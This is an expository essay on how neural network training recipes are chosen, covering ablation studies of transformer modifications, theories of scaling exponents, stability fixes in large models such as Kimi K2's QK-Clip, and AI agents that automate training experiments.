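When a gain grows with compute, the measured speed of progress also depends on the baseline model. In a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, the advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while the advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2.

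Finally, the LSTM in this comparison had a single layer, while the transformers had attention, skip connections and several layers. (A two-layer LSTM did worse than the single-layer one.) The experiment shows that these differences together changed the exponent, but not which of them was responsible.

### Most changes to the transformer did not help

By 2021 researchers had proposed many improvements to the transformer, but practitioners had adopted few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) implemented more than 40 of them in a single codebase at Google. They kept the hyperparameters fixed and, where possible, matched each modified model to a baseline of 223 million weights in either size or computation.

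Most of the modifications did not help. Those that did were mostly small changes, such as a different activation function, changes that added weights or slowed the model down, or changes developed in the same codebase used for the comparison. The baseline ended at a loss of 1.838. SwiGLU lowered it to 1.789 and RMSNorm to 1.821, at about the same speed. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts design, reached 1.758, but with five times as many weights. Fixup, which does not use normalization, raised the loss to 2.067.

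To check for implementation errors, the group wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct. Poor tuning is harder to rule out. The group tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly. Only two beat the first attempt, and the best still had a higher loss than the baseline, 2.265 against 2.182. This suggests that poor tuning doesn't explain that design's result, but it is little evidence about the other modifications. In comparisons of optimizers, the results changed a good deal once people tuned each one properly.

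In the Synthesizer results, the importance of matching tokens by content depended on the task. The "random" version of the model replaces this matching with a self-attention pattern that is the same for every text. The change lowered the score from 71.7 to 54.3 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, but only from 26.62 to 26.44 on English–German translation.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 configurations of newer modifications in models of 1.2 billion weights. They scored each model by its average on 12 standard tests and trained the baseline three times to measure how much scores varied by chance. With 19 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false success is 62%, so they also applied a stricter threshold. Two modifications passed. Softpick, which sets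 small attention weights to exactly zero, gained 0.9 percentage points. HybridNorm, which uses Pre-LN for attention and Post-LN for the feed-forward block, gained 0.7. Five modifications were clearly harmful.

HybridNorm then diverged in all three attempts at 3 billion weights. The larger model had 28 layers instead of 24, and deep Post-LN networks are known to be fragile, so someone relying on theory would have considered HybridNorm a risk. Seven other modifications with positive scores at the smaller size also beat the baseline at the larger one, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, though their order changed. But the larger baseline was trained only once, and an unusually poor run would have inflated all seven gains.

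The loss predicted some of the failures poorly. Replacing softmax in attention with a separate sigmoid for each score raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 points. Zhao and colleagues used the same learning rate for everything, as Narang and colleagues mostly had, so their results show that most modifications don't improve an existing recipe without tuning, though some might still help after it.

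### Different networks, similar results

If most changes make little difference, quite different networks might do equally well. The best-documented case is image recognition. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer and compared it with convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. On average over five datasets, the transformer matched their performance with a quarter to half of the compute. Many researchers concluded that attention was the better choice for large datasets.

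The convolutional networks in that comparison were ResNets, a design from 2015. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) updated the design, and the resulting networks matched or beat vision transformers of similar size. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about four billion labeled images, using up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's chips. Their networks matched the published results of vision transformers with comparable compute, and the best reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet. The networks came from the normalizer-free family and had neither attention nor normalization layers.

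The comparison uses other groups' published transformers, which may have been trained differently. Still, it suggests that much of the original two- to fourfold advantage came from ingredients other than attention. Convolution and attention seem to be interchangeable for recognizing images, whereas on text an LSTM falls further behind a transformer as compute grows.

Different networks can match in their outputs as well as their scores. A diffusion model makes pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Huijie Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023 that diffusion models with different architectures, trained on the same pictures, often produce nearly identical images from the same starting noise. Such a match is hardly possible by accident, unlike a match between two classifiers' accuracies, which are single numbers.

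Whether networks also represent things alike internally depends on the measure used. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that more capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even when one learns from text and another from pictures. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways in which larger networks can look more alike by chance. Many measures give unrelated networks a positive score that grows with their width. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck.

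To correct for both, they shuffled the examples in one network, so that its response to a picture of a dog might be paired with the other network's response to a sentence about a train. Any similarity left after shuffling is due to chance. After they accounted for this chance similarity, the trend toward convergence largely disappeared in measures that compare the whole arrangement of examples. The trend remained in a measure of which examples are each other's nearest neighbors, but the distances between neighbors did not converge.

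In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion that only local structure converges. They linked all the examples into a tree with the shortest possible total length and counted how many links two networks shared. This overlap also grew with model capability, but it weakened when the links' lengths also had to match. Both groups therefore find that networks come to agree on which things belong together, and much less on how far apart they are. The tree is less global than it sounds, however, because it always includes the link from each example to its nearest neighbor, and those links make up at least half of it.

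### What sets the exponent

A likely reason for this agreement is that the networks learn from the same data. If so, the data might also determine how quickly the loss falls, and several theories explain how.

One theory treats the data as points on a surface with $d$ dimensions. A network with $N$ weights can divide the surface into about $N$ patches, each with a width proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. If the network fits a linear function in each patch, its error grows with the square of the width, so the loss, which is the squared error, falls as $N^{-4/d}$. An exponent of 0.1 would correspond to 40 dimensions.

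Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a network learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful. If the $k$-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$, a network that has learned the first $n$ skills has a remaining loss proportional to

$$\sum_{k>n}k^{-(1+a)}\approx\frac{n^{-a}}{a}$$

which is a power law again. Kernel theories of lazy training get one from the spectrum of the kernel. Yizhou Liu and colleagues showed in 2025 that a network can also produce one by packing more features into its vectors than the vectors have dimensions. And Maissam Barkeshli and colleagues found power laws in 2026 when training on random walks through graphs, where the data contain no obvious power law at all.

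These theories all predict a power law, so observing that loss follows one doesn't favor any of them over the others. A theory also has to predict the correct exponent, without anyone adjusting a quantity such as $d$ or $a$ to fit the data.

### Predicting the exponent from text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) try to derive one kind of scaling law from two measurable properties of the text. This law applies when the model is large enough that only the amount of text $P$ limits the loss.

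The first is how quickly words lose their influence on later words. The strongest correlation between tokens $n$ positions apart falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ has a different meaning from the one in the Chinchilla formula. Estimates of a correlation from $P$ tokens have random errors of about $P^{-1/2}$. A model can detect the correlation only if it stands out from this noise, so the text reveals useful context up to a distance

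$$n^*\propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

The other property is how much a longer context helps. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous $n$, falls toward its limit as $n^{-\gamma}$. If the model quickly learns to use all the context within reach, the distance $n^*$ determines the loss:

$$L-L_\infty\propto (n^*)^{-\gamma}\propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the measured values are $\gamma=0.325$ and $\beta=0.88$. Doubling the useful context then requires $2^{1.76}$, or about 3.4, times as much text and cuts the avoidable loss by 20%. The predicted exponent is $0.185 \pm 0.013$ for TinyStories and $0.141 \pm 0.025$ for a collection of Wikipedia articles.

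They trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers on different amounts of this text, and the measured curves agreed with the predictions within the uncertainties, except at the largest amounts of TinyStories text. The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length should depend on the amount of data. When they rescaled the curves according to this prediction, the curves nearly coincided, which would probably not have happened if the theory had gotten the final exponent right by luck.

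On the prediction test, this is the best result so far for a scaling exponent. If the exponent could have been anything between 0 and 0.5, a wrong theory would land within 0.013 of the right value only about 5% of the time. The formula also has no adjustable constant. But the researchers had some freedom in measuring its inputs. In the Wikipedia text, the correlations fall at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another beyond that, and the researchers used the first rate because it covers the distances their models could reach. They also left out a bump at around ten tokens. Both choices are reasonable, but the researchers made them after seeing the data.

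The prediction also requires training a good model first. Nobody can count how often every long context occurs, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of models they had already trained on the largest amount of text. Several architectures, including one that isn't a transformer, gave nearly the same value, which suggests that $\gamma$ depends on the text rather than the network.

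The tests reached useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, while large language models train on trillions of tokens and can use contexts of 100,000 or more. The theory also leaves out model size and compute, so it doesn't predict the Chinchilla exponents or explain the gap between LSTMs and transformers.

The theory does offer a reason why so many changes to a recipe give constant gains. If the data fix the exponent for every network that learns quickly within its useful context, a better activation function or normalization layer can only shift the curve down. An ingredient could change the slope only by changing whether the network learns that quickly. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and kernel methods to fall outside this class and have worse exponents. They also don't think transformers are necessarily the best possible architecture. In simple artificial languages,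 convolutional networks needed less data than the theory's limit, because a filter that learns a pattern in one position can recognize it in every other position.

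## How builders of large models choose their recipes, and what automated search changes

Teams that train very large models must choose a complete recipe, including the parts no theory covers. Some publish reports on what they chose and, less often, why. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion weights, of which about 32 billion process any one token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from its competitor DeepSeek, describes a trained model with 1.6 trillion weights, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announces one with 2.8 trillion. Olmo 3 and Hugging Face's 3-billion-weight SmolLM3 are much smaller but have fuller documentation.

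### Reasons the builders give

The table lists the main reason for choosing each of ten ingredients. "Precedent" means the builders kept or borrowed something that had worked in an earlier model. An attention *head* is one of many copies of attention that run side by side in each layer.

| Model | Ingredient | Reason | What the builders had to go on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 | 384 experts, 8 used per token | Fitted law | More experts lowered the loss at equal compute |
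| Kimi K2 | 64 attention heads | Ablation | Doubling the heads lowered the loss by only 0.5–1.2% |
| Kimi K2 | Muon | Ablation | An earlier comparison with AdamW |
| Kimi K2 | Latent attention | Precedent | DeepSeek-V3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Constrained hyper-connections | Theory | A bound on how much the signal can grow |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Predicting extra tokens ahead | Precedent | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Kimi K3 | Attention residuals | Ablation | Slightly lower loss for 4% more training cost |
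| Kimi K3 | Quantile balancing | Theory | A proof that it can spread tokens evenly over experts |
| Olmo 3 | Placement of normalization | Precedent | OLMo 2 |
| SmolLM3 | Grouped-query attention | Ablation | It matched ordinary attention in a test model |

Another selection would give different counts. Both theory rows concern keeping a quantity under control. Neither theory predicts that the finished model will have a lower loss, and builders rely on experiments to find that out.

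The experiments often don't settle the final choice. Bai and colleagues varied the total number of experts while keeping eight active. To reach a loss of 1.5, a model with 64 experts needed 1.69 times as much compute as one with 384, and a model with 256 needed 1.15 times as much. They stopped at 384 because more experts would have complicated the hardware setup.

The best number of heads depends on which result one cares about. Using 128 heads instead of 64 would have lowered the loss by 0.5 to 1.2%. If loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, as in the earlier comparison of optimizers, that is equivalent to roughly 10 to 27% more training compute. Bai and colleagueschose 64 because 128 heads would have raised the compute needed to run the model on a text of 128,000 tokens by 83%.

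According to jianyuh's *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the builders of SmolLM3 ruled out mixture-of-experts designs because these need too much memory for the small devices the model was meant to run on. To save memory, they also used grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share keys and values. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* reports that grouped-query attention matched ordinary attention in a 3-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, while storing much less per token of context.

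### A skip connection designed from a bound

DeepSeek's new skip connection is the clearest case of theory shaping a very large model. It builds on *hyper-connections*, which replace the single stream of vectors running through the network with several parallel ones, four in DeepSeek-V4:

$$X_{\ell+1}=B_\ell X_\ell+C_\ell\,f_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell)$$

The rows of $X_\ell$ are the streams. $A_\ell$ mixes them into one input for the branch $f_\ell$, $C_\ell$ distributes the branch's output, and $B_\ell$ mixes the streams on the skip path. An ordinary skip connection leaves its input unchanged, but a learned $B_\ell$ can change it. If each of 60 blocks stretches the same direction by 10%, the signal in that direction grows about 300-fold. *mHC* (2025) attributes severe training instability to this loss of the identity path.

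DeepSeek's remedy is to force every $B_\ell$ to be *doubly stochastic*, meaning that its entries are never negative and each row and column adds up to one. Such a matrix cannot lengthen any vector. The product of two such matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the guarantee holds at any depth. The average of the streams also passes through the skip path unchanged.

The bound prevents growth but still allows shrinking. For example, if every block keeps 90% of each of two streams and takes 10% from the other, the difference between the streams shrinks to 80% of its previous size at each block. After 60 blocks, about a millionth of it is left, unless the branches keep restoring it. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) argues more generally that the constraint restores stability but limits what the network can express, and proposes a different constraint.

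Moonshot changed the skip connection in another way. In Kimi K3's *attention residuals*, each layer uses attention to select which earlier blocks' outputs to read. Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that this improved validation loss and test performance slightly but consistently, and raised costs by about 4% in training and 2% in use. Nobody has published a comparison of the two designs in the same model, so it is unknown whether they serve the same function.

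### How Kimi K2's attention scores exploded

Moonshot wanted to use Muon for Kimi K2 because Muon had clearly beaten AdamW at equal compute in its earlier tests. Before the main run, the team trained a smaller model with 53 billion weights, 9 billion of them active. Its largest attention scores soon passed 1,000.

If one token's score exceeds the next highest by 10 points, softmax gives the second token less than 0.005% of the weight. Such gaps are common when scores are in the hundreds, so a head can put nearly all its weight on a single token and receive almost no gradient to correct it. Bai and colleagues say that scores this high usually lead to loss spikes and sometimes to divergence.

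They rejected two known fixes. *Soft-capping* limits each score after the network has computed it, but the queries and keys behind the score can keep growing. Normalizing the queries and keys limits them directly, but it doesn't work with latent attention. To save memory, latent attention stores a compressed vector for each token and never reconstructs the full keys when the model is in use.

The team therefore looked at the scores head by head and found that only a few heads were exploding. Their fix, *QK-Clip*, acts on the weights of those heads alone. During each step, the program records the largest score in every head:

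$$S_{\max}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\max_{i,j}\;q_i\cdot k_j$$

If it exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the program shrinks that head's query and key matrices after the optimizer's update:

$$\gamma=\frac{\tau}{S_{\max}},\qquad W_q\leftarrow\sqrt\gamma\,W_q,\qquad W_k\leftarrow\sqrt\gamma\,W_k$$

With $\tau=100$, a head whose largest score is 400 has $\gamma=0.25$. The program halves that head's query and key matrices, so the same inputs would now give a score of 100. In latent attention, all heads share the part of the key that carries position information. Shrinking it would also affect heads whose scores are within the limit, so the program leaves it unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full $\gamma$.

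In the main run, the largest score rose quickly to 100 and stayed there until about 30% of the way through training, when it began to fall. An appendix to *Kimi K2* reports that 12.7% of the heads triggered the clip at least once in the first 70,000 steps, and none did later. The run covered 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the loss. In a model with 3 billion weights, a much stricter threshold of 30 made no visible difference to the loss, so the clip seems to do little harm.

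There was no second trillion-weight run without QK-Clip for comparison, so the main run doesn't show that the clip was needed. The evidence for that comes from the smaller run.

### Whether theory foresaw it

Builders already knew that attention scores can grow until training fails, which is why the two earlier fixes existed. Giorlandino and Goldt's theory also describes attention that is too sharp to train, but it assumes the weights are large from the start, whereas these scores grew during training. No theory appears to have predicted that replacing AdamW with Muon would make the problem worse.

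The appendix gives an explanation after the fact. A score can't exceed the following bound, apart from the factor $1/\sqrt d$:

$$|q_i\cdot k_j|\;\le\;\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|\,\|W_q\|\,\|W_k\|$$

Normalization keeps the inputs $x$ at a fixed size, so unbounded growth in the scores has to come from the largest singular values of the two matrices. That much is proven, but Moonshot's explanation of why Muon encourages this growth is a hypothesis. All the singular values of a Muon update are equal, while a few dominate in an Adam update, so Muon's updates may be more likely to line up with directions that are already strong in the weights and strengthen them further. The scores depend on the product of the two matrices, so growth in one multiplies growth in the other.

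In the supporting measurement, a 16-billion-weight model had more even singular values after training with Muon than with Adam. This shows that Muon spreads its changes over more directions, but not that the largest singular value grows faster. The derivation of Muon doesn't show that either, because it covers only a single step, not thousands of steps in the same direction.

Later work supports part of the diagnosis. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes the same growth in a model that combined Muon with Olmo 3's method of normalizing queries and keys. That method normalizes all heads of a layer together, so it fixes only their total size. With 32 heads, one head could in principle account for the entire total, which would make its queries and keys each $\sqrt{32}$ times their usual length and its scores 32 times as large. The growth stopped when the researchers normalized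 each head separately and changed nothing else.

They conclude that the cause is the interaction between Muon, which updates all heads of a layer as one matrix, and normalization across the layer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses a version of Muon that updates each head separately. Moonshot says this lets heads learn more adaptively, but it would also remove that interaction. Clipping, separate normalization and separate updates may therefore all serve the same function.

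Large scores aren't always harmful, however. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a maximum of about 4,800 in a finished 7-billion-weight Qwen model, with 26 to 28 heads above the threshold of 100 used for Kimi K2. The maximum changed by at most 1% during further training with either AdamW or Muon, and clipping was unnecessary. The threshold worked for Kimi K2, but it isn't a general limit on what a network can tolerate.

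### Fixes that nobody can explain

DeepSeek had more trouble training its V4 models. The loss spiked repeatedly, and going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only until the next spike. The team noticed that every spike came with extremely large activations in the mixture-of-experts layers, and that the *router*, which assigns tokens to experts, seemed to make them worse.

In one of their two fixes, the network computes each step with its current weights, but the router assigns tokens to experts using weights from some steps earlier. This takes about 20% more time, so the software turns it on only after a spike and later turns it off. The second fix keeps one of the two signals inside the SwiGLU blocks between −10 and 10 and caps the other at 10. Both fixes worked, but *DeepSeek-V4* says that a theoretical understanding of why "remains an open question".

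The second fix resembles the bounded curves that can replace normalization, so one might have expected it to help. But DeepSeek's models already had RMSNorm, Muon and constrained hyper-connections, and no theory indicated that these would not be enough or that the experts would be the weak spot.

Loss spikes remain common. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) calls them costly and harmful to the final model, and names stability as one of its four main concerns. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes an open model unrelated to Kimi K2, reports spikes and rollbacks in the training of its 375-billion-weight model.

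### What published recipes cannot show

The companies with the strongest models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, don't publish their recipes. Outsiders would not know if these companies' researchers had better theories, or had found that one of the ingredients above is useless.

Published recipes are selective too. Hugging Face warns in its playbook that reports show only what worked, with "a bit of rosy retrospection". Reports also rarely show how much each part contributed. Moonshot credits Kimi K3 with about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, but its announcement doesn't show how much of that gain came from the new attention, the new skip connections, the sparser experts or the better data. Fully open releases such as *Olmo 3* are more useful as evidence because they include the training data and intermediate stages, so others can rerun parts of the work.

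Agreement between reports is weak evidence if builders copy each other. Suppose a team that tests an ingredient properly reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time. If five teams test it independently and agree, the odds that they are right rise by a factor of $4^5$, or 1,024. If four of them copied the first, the odds rise only by a factor of 4.

Builders of large models often copy from earlier ones, which is sensible when a failed run is so expensive. Kimi K2 has the same number of layers as DeepSeek-V3 and sends each token to the same number of experts, and DeepSeek-V4 keeps V3's value for every setting its report doesn't mention. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* traces Kimi K3's latent attention and its approach to balancing experts back to DeepSeek. Raschka notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in November 2026, replaces all 24 of K3's latent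 attention layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) says Olmo 3 inherited its placement of normalization from its predecessor.

Departures from common practice are more informative. Kimi K3 has no position encoding in any layer, although switching to a better position encoding was one of the more valuable changes in Gundlach's ablations. Three-quarters of its layers use a form of attention that keeps a running summary of the text in which older tokens fade. genaiassembling explains that this fading also gives the model information about token order, which is the function a position encoding would otherwise serve.

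Moonshot also dropped the usual pretrained starting weights for the part of K3 that processes images. *Kimi K3*, by Diogenes / Oratis, reports that training this part from scratch gave equally good results on vision tests and avoided frequent spikes in the gradients. Both removals worked at 2.8 trillion weights, a scale at which removals are rarely tried.

### Letting AI agents run the experiments

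If most choices come from experiments, AI agents can run those experiments. In March 2026 Karpathy released *autoresearch*, which gives a coding agent the training program of a small language model. The agent edits the program, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model improved. AI Productivity reports about 12 experiments an hour on one GPU. The programmer Simon Willison describes a variant that Shopify's chief executive used to speed up a web template engine, so the method isn't specific to neural networks.

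Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together they cut the training time of a larger, though still small, model by 11%, or about half a percent each. With 700 attempts, some changes will seem to help by luck. Even if none had any effect, about 35 would still pass a test with a 5% error rate. The check on the larger model is therefore the important result. According to AI Productivity, the changes, found on a 12-layer model, still worked on a 24-layer one, and their gains added up.

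Karpathy had already tuned the program by hand, so an 11% gain is respectable. But doubling the depth is a mild test, since HybridNorm helped a model with 24 layers and made one with 28 diverge. The changes Karpathy listed were also mostly corrections to settings, such as Adam's averaging constants, the weight decay schedule and a missing multiplier in the attention scores. The agent produced a better program, but people had to work out why it was better.

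People have searched in a similar way in the nanoGPT speedruns, a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss on eight GPUs as fast as possible. The record fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to under 3 minutes in 2025. The optimizer Muon first became known there, and developers now use it to train models with over a trillion weights, so a search on small models can find methods that also work on large ones. But we can't tell from one success how many of the contest's other tricks would work at that size.

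AI has found larger gains in *kernels*, the low-level programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, has language models propose changes to a program and keeps those that score best. It made one kernel 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Moonshot AI says an early version of its Kimi K3 model did most of the team's kernel optimization late in development. In a case study that genaiassembling describes, K3 cut the running time of DeepSeek's sparse attention by 55%.

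Engineers can check a faster kernel without a theory of learning, because it performs the same operation as the old one and they can compare the outputs. But changing the recipe produces a different network, and to check the change on a large model, they have to train it.

Short experiments do weaken one argument for theory. At five minutes a run, one GPU would need ten years to try all the million or so versions of a recipe with 20 optional ingredients, but a thousand GPUs would need less than four days. Exhaustive search is therefore possible for very small models. But it would rank the recipes only for five-minute runs, and researchers would still need a reason to expect the same ranking in a run of several months.

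### If AI does the theory

The more ambitious version of the argument is that AI will also supply that reason. An AI system able to do research can derive and test equations, not just tune settings, and it could do so faster than people. Human theorists would then be working on a problem that AI is about to solve.

Simon and colleagues state the objection as "AI will understand itself before we do" and give three replies. First, theory is already useful, so work on it brings benefits soon. Second, AI working alone is unlikely to produce a sudden solution, and they expect human scientists working with AI to make the breakthroughs during a transitional period. Third, people who want to oversee AI systems need a theory that humans can follow, unless they trust the systems to police themselves.

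The second reply is a forecast that depends on how quickly AI improves, and AI is improving fast. The third doesn't depend on that, but it shows only that people should be able to understand and check the theory, not that they must discover it themselves. It also assumes that a theory of training would help with oversight. Simon and colleagues themselves place learning mechanics furthest from the study of a model's goals and personality, with research on the internal mechanisms of trained networks in between.

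AI could also make theories easier to test. Experiments that disable a single function of an ingredient, like De and Smith's on batch normalization, are tedious to run across many depths, batch sizes and optimizers. An agent that can run hundreds of trials a day could run them, provided that a person or system has an explanation to test. Autoresearch as Karpathy set it up rewards only a better score, not an explanation for it.

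### Do builders rely on theory?

The first reply, that theory is already useful, can be checked against the training reports. The same paper concedes that theory plays little role in daily practice, so the reply can be true only if "theory" has Simon's broad meaning, which includes fitted scaling laws and short calculations.

By that standard, builders do use theory. A Muon update for a matrix with $n$ rows and $m$ columns has singular values of 1, so the root mean square of its entries is

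$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\max(n,m)}}$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix that is 0.016, far smaller than a typical Adam update. Moonshot multiplies the update by $0.2\sqrt{\max(n,m)}$, which makes the size 0.2 for every matrix. DeepSeek does the same with 0.18, with the stated aim of reusing learning rates that suit AdamW. The dependence on matrix size comes from algebra and the constant comes from experience, and using both saves builders a new search for learning rates.

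The K2-Horizon team chooses weight decay by setting the number of steps over which AdamW averages its updates, $1/(\eta\lambda)$. Kosson and colleagues base their account of learning-rate transfer on the same quantity. For the learning rate, the team ran small experiments, some of which tested whether a rate still works when the number of experts grows. Kimi K3's quantile balancing uses the distribution of the router's scores to calculate how to spread tokens over 896 experts. This removes a setting that somebody had to choose for DeepSeek-V3, the size of the small steps used to adjust the balance.

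Builders of large models use theory to control particular quantities, such as the size of an update, the growth of a signal and the load on an expert. They rely on these calculations in runs they can't afford to repeat, and some of the calculations replace tuning. But theory doesn't determine the recipe as a whole. Builders still choose attention heads, experts and optimizers by running ablations, fitting curves and borrowing from other people's models. When a large run becomes unstable, the team monitors its measurements until it finds a quantity to clip.

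Automated search will probably change what this test measures. Where an agent can retune a small model overnight, a theory that reduces tuning is less useful, and builders may ignore it even if it is correct. Such theory should stay useful longest in calculations that connect small networks with large ones, because no agent can run 700 trials at the scale of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was trained on 33 trillion tokens.
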